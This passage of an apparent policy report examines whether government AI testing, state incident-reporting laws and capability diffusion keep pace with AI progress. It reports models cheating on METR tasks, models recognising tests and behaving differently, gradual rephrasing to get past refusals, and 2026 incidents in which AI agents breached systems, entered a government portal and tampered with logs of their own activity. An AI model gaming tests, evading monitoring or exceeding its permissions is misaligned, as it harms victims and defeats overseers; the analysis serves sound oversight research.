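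Novices also get less out of a model than experts do. Experts wrote the questions in the written tests in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or whether the answer is wrong. Anthropic found the same problem with Mythos 5.1. The model tended to present optimistic plans and correct them only when someone objected, so users who couldn't spot an error kept it in their plans. Practice with AI did not obviously help, since people in the trial who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

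These obstacles may be weaker than they look. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. AI users struggled more with a task that required analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right materials, and the models often gave wrong answers on it. This task is mainly digital, and the RNA test suggests that later models are much better at related work. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models might therefore find a larger effect, even if AI had become no better at teaching manual skills.

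Physical work is also less of an obstacle for people who know how to do it. A team of trained biologists would mainly need ideas, specialist knowledge and time, which Mythos 5 seemed to provide in the crop exercise. A trial with novices can't detect that kind of help. Researchers still disagree about whether AI mostly empowers beginners or makes experts more efficient, so a government that tested for only one effect could miss the other.

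Anthropic limits access to its models' advanced biology skills, but it thinks a highly capable state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting around those limits, for example by stealing a model's parameters. It does not believe such states are currently prioritizing this.

Developers have also built hundreds of specialised AI models that analyse or design biological molecules. These tools are easier to get, and general-purpose AI agents can now operate some of them for less skilled users. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those high-risk tools were fully open source. Another study found safeguards in only 3% of 375 tools. Company thresholds such as CB-1 don't apply to tools that other people build, and the NSA's classified tests cover only cyber capabilities.

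## How long do government tests take, and what can they miss?

Under an executive order of June 2026, a developer can give the US government up to 30 days with a frontier model before sharing it with other partners. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by about 16% in 30 days, so a test result is still roughly right at the end. At ten times that pace, hacking ability would grow more than fourfold. The tests also have errors, some as large as a year's progress.

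### How a model reaches American testers

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, works through agreements with individual developers. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*, it announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the total to five, none of them with Meta.

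The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST doesn't state how long CAISI's 40 or more evaluations took, or how many came before a model's release. If all of them date from after August 2024, CAISI completed about two a month.

Executive Order 14409 created a separate route, which runs through the security agencies. Its text in the Federal Register sets out four steps:

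1. Several agencies develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing meets that description. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
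4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

The order sets no time limit for the second step. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still comply. The order also doesn't specify what kind of access testers get, such as whether the developer has to switch off the model's safeguards. It does let developers attach conditions on confidentiality and use.

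The order's 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which may be weeks or months before its public release. Press reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026, it had no date for a public release. Under the order, the government's 30 days would have come before those companies got access. The order doesn't address developers that skip the partner stage and release a model directly to the public.

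CAISI has no named role in this process. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, are in charge. They have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they design the process. But NIST isn't among the bodies the NSA's director consults about a particular model, so CAISI, which has the government's most experienced testers of commercial models, may have no say in which models the process covers.

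### A framework that few people have read

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". A White House official told reporters that the agencies finished it by the August 1 deadline. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details by the morning of August 4, when the White House was due to brief them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

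On August 3, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say when companies would start using the framework. A day later, three people familiar with the discussions said the administration did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that no agreements were announced from the August meeting. On September 10, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

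There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass and an attacker could learn from them which techniques the government thinks models are good at. These reasons don't apply to basic facts such as how many days testers get, which version of a model they receive and what happens if the model exceeds the threshold. Outsiders need those facts to judge whether the process is fast enough. Semafor adds that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing what that involved.

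People familiar with the plans expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If they were right, the order formalized existing practice and moved part of it to the NSA, but it may not have given testers much more time.

### Are biology and chemistry left out?

The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, and it doesn't mention biology, chemistry or weapons of any kind. So the order wouldn't cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

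That is less of a gap for general-purpose models, because those best at hacking also tend to be strong in other fields. Once a developer hands over a covered model, the order does not forbid the government from also asking it about viruses, unless the developer's conditions rule that out. The gap matters more for specialised biology tools, which may have no hacking ability.

IAPS, an AI policy institute, also reads the order as focused on cybersecurity, but its executive director, Jenny Marron, thinks it begins to build institutions the government will need as AI advances. The agencies could later add biology to the same process, but they would need different experts, and the order itself provides no funding.

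For now, testing AI models for weapons-related skills depends on CAISI and the companies. CAISI's agreements cover national security in general, and it has continued this work, releasing a chemistry test called DualChem four months after the order. But the order gives no agency the job of deciding when a model's biology skills become dangerous, so a developer has even less reason to expect government scrutiny of those skills than of its model's hacking skills.

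The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, mentions biosecurity and chemical threats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls on companies to monitor their models for such risks during training and use, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. An auditor could meet the accord's terms without testing what the model can do, because the auditor's job is to check the controls.

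### Trouble at the testing centre

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause lasted much longer than the 60 days the order allowed for setting up the process, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

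The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April, a new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The centre's budget of $10 million a year limits how much testing it can do. If it spent the whole budget on two evaluations a month, it would have a little over $400,000 for each. If progress became ten times faster and developers produced ten times as many models worth testing, it would have about $42,000 for each. At Mythos Preview's prices, ten attempts at one of AISI's simulated networks, each using the full allowance of 100 million tokens, would cost between $25,000 and $125,000. Developers may let government testers use their models for free, but the centre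 would still have to pay staff to check the results.

### Should American testers go first?

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

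The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

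Anthropic had already declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described this as the company's second refusal in a month. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

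On October 11, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, so American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters story about that report, but neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had yet commented, so the only source for the reversal is the Telegraph. Even if the report is accurate, AISI had missed the chance to examine Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic first shared it.

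The American argument has some merit, because a government that learns of a new way to break into its own networks has reason to fix them before more people know, and each extra organisation with access is another place from which the model or the test results could leak. But it takes longer for two governments to test in turn than at the same time. If each took 30 days, hacking ability would grow by about a third before the second one finished, or about 18-fold if AI progress were ten times faster. AISI also has a much larger budget than CAISI and its own simulated networks, so making it wait could delay the discovery of something that American testers had missed.

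The episode also showed that AISI's access depends on the goodwill of foreign companies. A request from those companies' own government was enough to put it in doubt. De Zoete's "trusted relationships" with developers are useful, but AISI can't base its plans on them as it could on a legal right.

### What fits into 30 days?

While testers examine a model, the best models still inside the company keep improving. The tested model stays the same unless its developer sends a newer version. Thirty days is about a fifth of a 4.7-month doubling time, so by the growth formula the company's best models improve by a factor of 2^0.21, or about 1.16. At ten times the pace, 30 days contains just over two doublings, and they improve by a factor of about 4.3.

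In the hypothetical case, models become dangerous three doublings after the first sign. A test that found the first sign and took the full 30 days would use up about 7% of the warning at today's pace. At ten times the pace, it would use up 70%, leaving the government less than two weeks to do everything else.

Few tests would need the full 30 days. A computer can put hundreds of written questions to a model and mark the answers in hours, and testers can run many attempts at a hacking exercise at the same time. Interpreting the results takes longer, as do tests that involve people. The table lists three examinations with known dates alongside the order's limit. It compares them all with the doubling time for hacking, although only the first two rows concern hacking.

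| Examination | Length | Growth at a 4.7-month doubling time | Growth at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI goes from "cannot rule out" to confirming that GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | 25 days | 13% | 3.4 times |
| Longest access under the US order | 30 days | 16% | 4.3 times |
| Laboratory sessions in the novice biology trial of 2025 | 57 days | 32% | 16 times |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | 78 days | 46% | 44 times |

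OpenAI took 25 days to go from a suspicion to a conclusion about Astra, even though it had built the model, had unlimited access to it and probably began testing before its first announcement on August 7. Outside testers would start with less knowledge of the model, so 30 days may be barely enough for a hard case even at the current pace.

The biology trial would not fit within the 30-day limit, even without the months of analysis that followed. The limit therefore favours written questions and hacking exercises over studies of what people can do with a model's help. Even if the government extended the order to biology, its testers would have to rely mostly on written tests, which are a poor guide to what novices achieve in a laboratory.

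Testers can save time by writing the questions, building the networks and recruiting participants before they receive a model, and they can reuse all of this for the next one. How well that works depends on whether the prepared tests are still hard enough.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR's current suite contains 228 tasks. Only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or more, which is too few for a reliable result. A model that succeeds at such tasks only 55% of the time would solve all five about once in 20 tests, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would fail at least one task in two out of three tests. On these five tasks alone, testers could easily mistake the weaker model for the stronger. Repeated attempts help somewhat, but a model that happens to have learned the trick to one task will solve it every time.

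Testers need longer tasks, which are slow to make because someone has to do each one to find out how long it takes a person. A 160-hour task takes an expert a month of full-time work, which is as long as the whole access period under the order. Timing three people on each of 100 such tasks would take about 25 years of expert labour, or a year with 25 experts. Testers could instead estimate the times, as AISI does for most of its tasks, but the result would be less certain.

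Faster progress makes it harder to build new test suites in time. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows from 16 hours to 160 hours in about 16 months, which leaves time to build a new suite. At ten times that pace, the same growth would take about seven weeks. Testers would have to build tasks for models far more capable than any they had seen, and guess which skills would matter.

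A test suite that is too easy is especially misleading when AI progress speeds up, because officials could see flat results for several months just as the models are improving fastest.

Old tests can also give misleadingly high scores. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built DualChem, told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to tests that many people have seen. They then score well without having the general skill the test is meant to measure. Scale kept DualChem's questions private to avoid this. The NSA's classified tests have the same advantage, but secrecy prevents outside experts from pointing out questions that are wrong, too easy or irrelevant to a real attack.

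### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR published a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

When a model takes a shortcut instead of solving a task properly, testers can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. None of these is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a solution it never produced. If the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks, leaving out those attempts removes the ones testers need most. In a hacking test, the shortcut may itself be evidence of skill, for example if the model broke into the scoring software.

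The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At METR's recent doubling time of about three months, that is almost 14 months of progress. The choice of scoring method matters far more than any change to the model during a 30-day test.

In the hypothetical case, the first sign is the ability to do five-hour tasks, and the dangerous level is 40-hour tasks. A horizon of 11.3 hours would mean the government still had time, while 71 hours would be past the dangerous level. The comparison is loose because METR tests mainly software work and the hypothetical case is about hacking, but it shows that officials can have complete test results and still not know whether a model has reached the dangerous level.

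The two higher figures are also well beyond the length of METR's tasks, so they are extrapolated from the data. Harder tasks would narrow the range, as would stricter control of the test environment, since a model with no access to the answers or the scoring software has fewer ways to cheat. Testers who find a loophole have to close it and rerun the affected tasks, which is difficult if their access to the model is about to end.

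### What testers fail to bring out

Most other errors make a model look weaker than it is. For example, a larger token budget raised AISI's time horizon estimate sevenfold, which is equivalent to about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

An error of that size could eliminate the warning. Suppose testers using the small budget find that a model has just reached a five-hour horizon, the first sign in the hypothetical case. With the larger budget, its horizon would be 35 hours, close to the dangerous level of 40. The government would expect 14 months of warning but have less than one.

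A test can also miss a capability if it allows too few attempts. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each simulated network. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 has about a 60% chance of failing all ten, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts with it will almost certainly succeed at least once. A score of zero from ten attempts therefore can't rule out a success rate that a patient criminal would find useful, though not every model that scores zero is dangerous. Against a real target, each failed attempt risks alerting someone, so the number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the defences.

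Skilled elicitation takes time because testers have to learn what a new model is good at, write tools that suit it and sometimes train it further on the task in question. The developer's staff may have worked with the model for months by the time the government receives it. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available, which for an open-weight model is indefinitely. A small team working for thirty days is therefore likely to miss some capabilities that the model's users will eventually find.

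A model can also become more capable after the test. The developer may keep training it or connect it to new tools, and outsiders can build software that lets several copies work together. CAISI's agreements allow it to test models again after release. Attackers may already have access to the improved model by then, but retesting is still better than relying on an outdated result.

How long a test result stays useful depends on how much the model gains from later tools and how far below the dangerous level it scored. If later tools might make the model twice as capable, testers should treat a score at half the dangerous level as already dangerous. Repeating the test on a fixed schedule would be better still, and this is easier if the test is automated.

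### Refusals and single questions

Testers usually check a model's safeguards by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. In a paper published on November 13, 2026, Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user can start with innocent questions and gradually change the subject, or ask for the same thing in several ways.

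A government may tolerate a dangerous capability if it believes that safeguards will contain it. Even a 99% refusal rate may not be enough, because a user who can freely rephrase a request 100 times may need only one answer. The DualChem results are another reason for caution. Models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. The models' judgments of how serious a question was also differed considerably from those of experts.

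Tests with longer conversations are more realistic, but they take more time to run and mark because testers have to try many different paths and judge whether several harmless-looking answers add up to something dangerous. In biology and chemistry, that judgment requires an expert, which is another reason why a thorough evaluation of weapons risks takes longer than one of hacking.

### When a model recognises a test

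All of these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. That assumption is weaker now that models more often distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. Models may recognize tests because the tasks tend to be tidier than ordinary work, with a clear goal and an invented company as the target, and because developers have trained them on a great deal of writing about AI testing.

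A model that recognises a test might refuse more requests, put less work into a task or follow rules more carefully. This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of skill. No model can fake an ability it lacks, so a high score on a hacking exercise is still good evidence that the model can hack. Low scores and consistently good conduct during testing are weaker evidence than they used to be.

Repeating a test reduces errors that come from chance, but if a model behaves differently in every test than it does in ordinary work, 1,000 attempts will be misleading in the same way as ten. More realistic tests should help, though they take longer to build. Testers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work, but the records they need for that belong to the developer.

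## How soon do governments learn what happens inside AI companies?

Government testers often see a model only shortly before its release, by which time the developer's staff may already have used it to help build its successor. If automated research speeds up AI progress, the speed-up will begin while the model is used only inside the company, when outsiders know least about it.

### What happens before release

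A model in internal use can differ a great deal from the version customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give their own researchers a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. Companies may also let the internal model read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A test of the public version can therefore miss what the internal one could do with its extra tools and permissions.

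After a model is released, users report problems, researchers and journalists examine it, and competitors compare it with their own. While a model stays inside the company, officials learn only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies must give the regulator trial plans and results before and during testing.

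Suppose a new model doubles the pace of AI progress, and its developer uses it for three months before release. If hacking ability had been doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 2.4-fold inside the company in those three months, instead of 1.6-fold. In the hypothetical case, the danger arrives three doublings after the first sign, which would now take about seven months. A government that needed six months to respond would be ready about a month early if it learned of the first sign immediately, but about two months late if it learned only at release, three months later.

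Clymer and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on how much time passes between a company telling its government about a catastrophic capability and malicious or irresponsible people getting hold of it. A long period of internal use therefore isn't bad in itself. If the company reports the capability on the first day, each further month of internal use gives defenders another month to prepare, provided nobody steals the model. Only the company benefits from those months if it says nothing until release.

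### How long do models stay inside?

Developers seldom publish the date on which their staff began using a model. A few cases give a minimum.

| Model | Evidence | Minimum time inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI announced test results on December 20, 2024, and released the model on April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| An Anthropic test model | It submitted visa applications in both May and August 2026 | About 2 months |
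| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI discussed its hacking ability on August 7, 2026, and still had not released it on September 1 | 25 days |

These cases suggest that one to four months is a reasonable estimate, though probably a low one, since a company's staff can use a model before the company announces it. The estimate is rough because OpenAI may have changed o3 between the announcement and the release, and because the second row assumes that the same model submitted all the applications. Three cases are also too few to show whether internal periods are getting longer.

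If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 80% in four months. At ten times that pace, it would grow more than 350-fold in the same period.

A rule that applied only at public release might never cover a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations rather than the public. American state laws partly avoid this problem by defining deployment as making a model available to any third party for use, although giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count.

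### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

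All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including the reports on internal use in the table below.

The European Union's AI Act sets the legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how those that sign it can meet them.

| Law | What developers report | Deadline | Recipient | Start date | Does it cover internal use? |
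|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 | Yes. Large developers also summarise their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 | Yes, with similar summaries |
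| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Yes, with similar summaries |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | August 2, 2025 | Probably, but detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |

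If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The EU code allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

It is unclear when incident reporting begins in Illinois. Morrison Foerster gives 2028 as the start date only for published safety frameworks and independent audits. The wording of Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could mean that incident reports also start in 2028.

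At the current pace, the difference between 72 hours and 15 days hardly matters. AI hacking ability grows by 1% to 2% in three days and by about 7% in 15 days. If progress were ten times faster, hacking ability would grow by about 16% in three days and double in 15 days.

The state reports also go to offices that don't test frontier models. California's law allows but doesn't require the state to pass an incident report to the federal government. The state must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it has no deadline for deciding. CAISI or the NSA could therefore learn of an incident much later than state officials do, or not at all. The White House's demand that companies report security incidents to the federal government might help, though it carries no stated penalty.

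### A dangerous test result is not an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

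A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same thresholds for harm.

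The first three events all require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that could help design a pathogen, the theft alone would not meet California's definition, and the developer would have to report it under the first category only after someone had been hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment to the bill limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

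An alarming score on a hacking or biology test isn't an incident under any of the four definitions. The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines therefore don't apply when a company discovers a dangerous capability, which is what a government would most want to know early.

A large developer might mention the result in its regular summary of internal risks. If the capability appeared the day after one summary, the state could wait three months for the next. In that time, hacking ability would grow by about 56% at the current pace, or more than 80-fold at ten times that pace. At the faster pace, the capability could go from its first sign to a dangerous level between two summaries.

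Companies also have some control over the schedule. California lets a developer choose another "reasonable" interval and inform the state in writing. New York's office and the Illinois agency have to agree to any change.

The summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so their value depends on how often and how carefully a company assesses that risk. The company can't ignore the subject, because it has to publish and follow a framework for managing the risk. But if it assesses a model once and then gives the model new tools, the next summary may describe the model as it was before it had them.

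Large developers also have to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. They can publish it on the day of deployment, which gives officials no advance notice.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Penalties this small are unlikely to deter a company that expects a large advantage from not reporting, though bad publicity might.

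### Where internal use escapes the rules

Before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper studied the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that all four could leave internal deployment without the intended oversight.

Part of the problem is deciding when a company has gone from experimenting with a model to using it. Laws in California and New York require a company's framework to explain how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". Ten engineers might try a model for a week, then 100 might rely on it for a month, without the company making a decision that clearly triggered a review.

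It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act applies to AI that companies use only internally. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", with an exemption for systems made solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up the development of a commercial model shouldn't qualify for the exemption. But the duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places one "on the market". Under an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Internal use in the EU is therefore probably covered, though Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries as untested. This reading is less certain to cover a model that staff used only in California.

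Models in internal use can also change constantly, because no customer needs a stable version. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then trains it a little further each day in February and connects it to new tools. By March, the model may be much more capable, even if no single change met the company's own definition of a substantial modification. The EU code requires a new assessment when a developer has reason to believe its earlier safety case no longer holds, but again the developer makes that judgment.

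Regulators also can't demand documents about a model if they don't know it exists. Under the proposed federal law, the Department of Energy could request a developer's code, training data and model parameters. But the department would first have to know which company to ask, and the bill would punish a refusal only if the developer released the model outside the company.

New York's law reduces this problem by requiring large developers to register, though they don't have to list their models. Registration may matter most for new or little-known companies, since regulators already know the biggest developers. Regulators have a harder time finding out what OpenAI or Anthropic has built since its last release.

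The AI Act goes a little further. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will meet the computing threshold for "systemic risk", which can happen before training ends. Officials then know that a large model is coming, but they learn little about what it will be able to do. Kwon and Casper say that for a model that remains internal, EU regulators mainly receive a "high-level description" of the company's safety processes.

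An employee could alert the government before an incident happens or a quarterly summary is due. California protects employees who tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices an alarming result might not qualify. Other California laws do protect employees who report violations. Illinois protects a similar group, but New York's law has no equivalent.

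None of these laws requires companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies should report. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest measures that governments could collect in confidence, including how often AI makes high-stakes research decisions, how often it undermines oversight, and how a company divides its computing power between uses. New York's law allows the state's new office to consider additional reporting requirements (New York State Senate, 2026), so the state might be able to ask for such figures without passing another law.

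### Five incidents in 2026

Several incidents give some idea of how long governments wait in practice. Four dates help show where the delays occurred: when the event happened, when the company discovered it, when a government received notice and when the public found out.

| Incident | Event | Company discovery | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during cybersecurity tests | From April | Unclear | Unclear | July 30 |
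| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear | Confirmed in September |
| Anthropic's test model submits US visa applications | May and August | Unclear | October 8 | October |
| OpenAI's agent enters a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June 18 | August | September 10 | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | July 11–13 | July 20 | Unclear | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 |

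The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI discovered it sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and told the government 10 to 40 days later. If OpenAI had reported it within 72 hours of discovery, the total would still have been between 47 and 77 days, because a reporting deadline doesn't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident.

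If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about half in 84 days. At ten times that pace, it would grow almost 60-fold in the same period.

OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the Hugging Face attack much faster, seven to nine days after it happened. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, so OpenAI did not have to find the first evidence of a break-in itself. A victim with good security staff can shorten the detection lag considerably, but if the victim notices nothing, the developer has to find the incident in its own records.

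For the other incidents, the available dates don't separate the time the company took to discover the incident from the time it took to decide to tell someone. The public learned about the earliest of the Anthropic breaches between 91 and 120 days after it happened. In the Gemini case, confirmation took between 93 and 152 days. As with the visa applications, much of this time may have passed before the companies noticed anything.

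Most of these incidents would probably not have triggered California's reporting duty, the only one of the three state duties then in force. The visa form was never processed, so it caused no death or injury, and entering the portal is not known to have caused any either. The Hugging Face attack is a closer case because the agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity during a test of hacking skills, not a test designed to provoke deception. If the attack also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by August 4, 15 days after tracing it.

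The Medicare case also shows the limits of rules based on location. Under California's law, reports go to a California office, and a company doesn't have to tell a foreign government that its agent has entered that government's systems. Australia depended on OpenAI choosing to tell it or on detecting the intrusion itself.

### Would a new capability come to light as quickly?

These delays are weak evidence of how soon a government would learn about a new capability. The victim of an intrusion may find traces of it on their own computers even if the developer doesn't notice it, but a capability that appears in training leaves no traces outside the company. So governments might wait longer to learn about a capability than about an incident.

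However, the government could learn about a dangerous capability faster than it learned about any of the five incidents if the company expects the capability and tests for it. Developers may not be looking for a stray visit to a government website, but they do test new models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, for example, made its concern about GPT-6 Astra public before it released the model. The government could take much longer to learn about a capability that nobody thought to test for.

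The five cases are also unlikely to be typical, because they include only incidents that someone has discovered and disclosed. If an agent entered a system in August 2026 and nobody noticed for a year, the case won't appear in any table until August 2027. The known delays are therefore likely to be shorter than the average for all incidents. But the publicity around Hugging Face may have led companies to search their old records. That would have uncovered several long-hidden incidents at once and made long delays look more common than they will be once companies check regularly.

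An incident doesn't necessarily involve a new capability. Anthropic's breaches happened in tests the company had set up incorrectly, and an older model might have done the same under the same conditions. Better containment could end such incidents without improving anyone's knowledge of what the newest models can do.

The reporting laws may not produce much better data. California's form covers the date of an incident, why it qualifies, what happened and whether it involved internal use. The law doesn't require the form to include the date the company discovered the incident, even though the 15-day deadline runs from that date. For a dangerous capability, a regulator would need to know when the model first showed it, when staff first saw the test result and when the company decided the result was serious. None of the state laws requires a developer to report these dates.

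## How much time is left to act once a capability is known?

When a developer discovers that its model has a dangerous capability, other developers' models usually don't have it yet. The government's time to act runs out when someone who would misuse the capability can build, download or steal an equally capable model. In 2026, models that anyone could download were roughly four to seven months behind the best models at hacking, and most government responses take longer than that.

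### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the spread with a simple model. A developer that invests i dollars in training gets a model with performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

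These improvements reduce the cost of a given level of performance each year, so developers with smaller budgets can reach it (the "access effect"). They also increase the performance that a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody has reached before (the "performance effect"). A dangerous capability therefore tends to appear first at a few large companies and spread to smaller ones later. By then the large companies usually have better models, which they may be able to use for defence.

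How long a capability takes to spread depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and a second developer has 1/B as much computing power as the leader. If neither developer's computing power changes, the second reaches the capability log(B)/log(g) years after the leader. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g between 3 and 60. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then be about 25 months behind if g is 3 and 7 months behind if g is 60.

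One real pair of models fits the high end better. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored almost as well on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot used about a tenth as much computing power, though the computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

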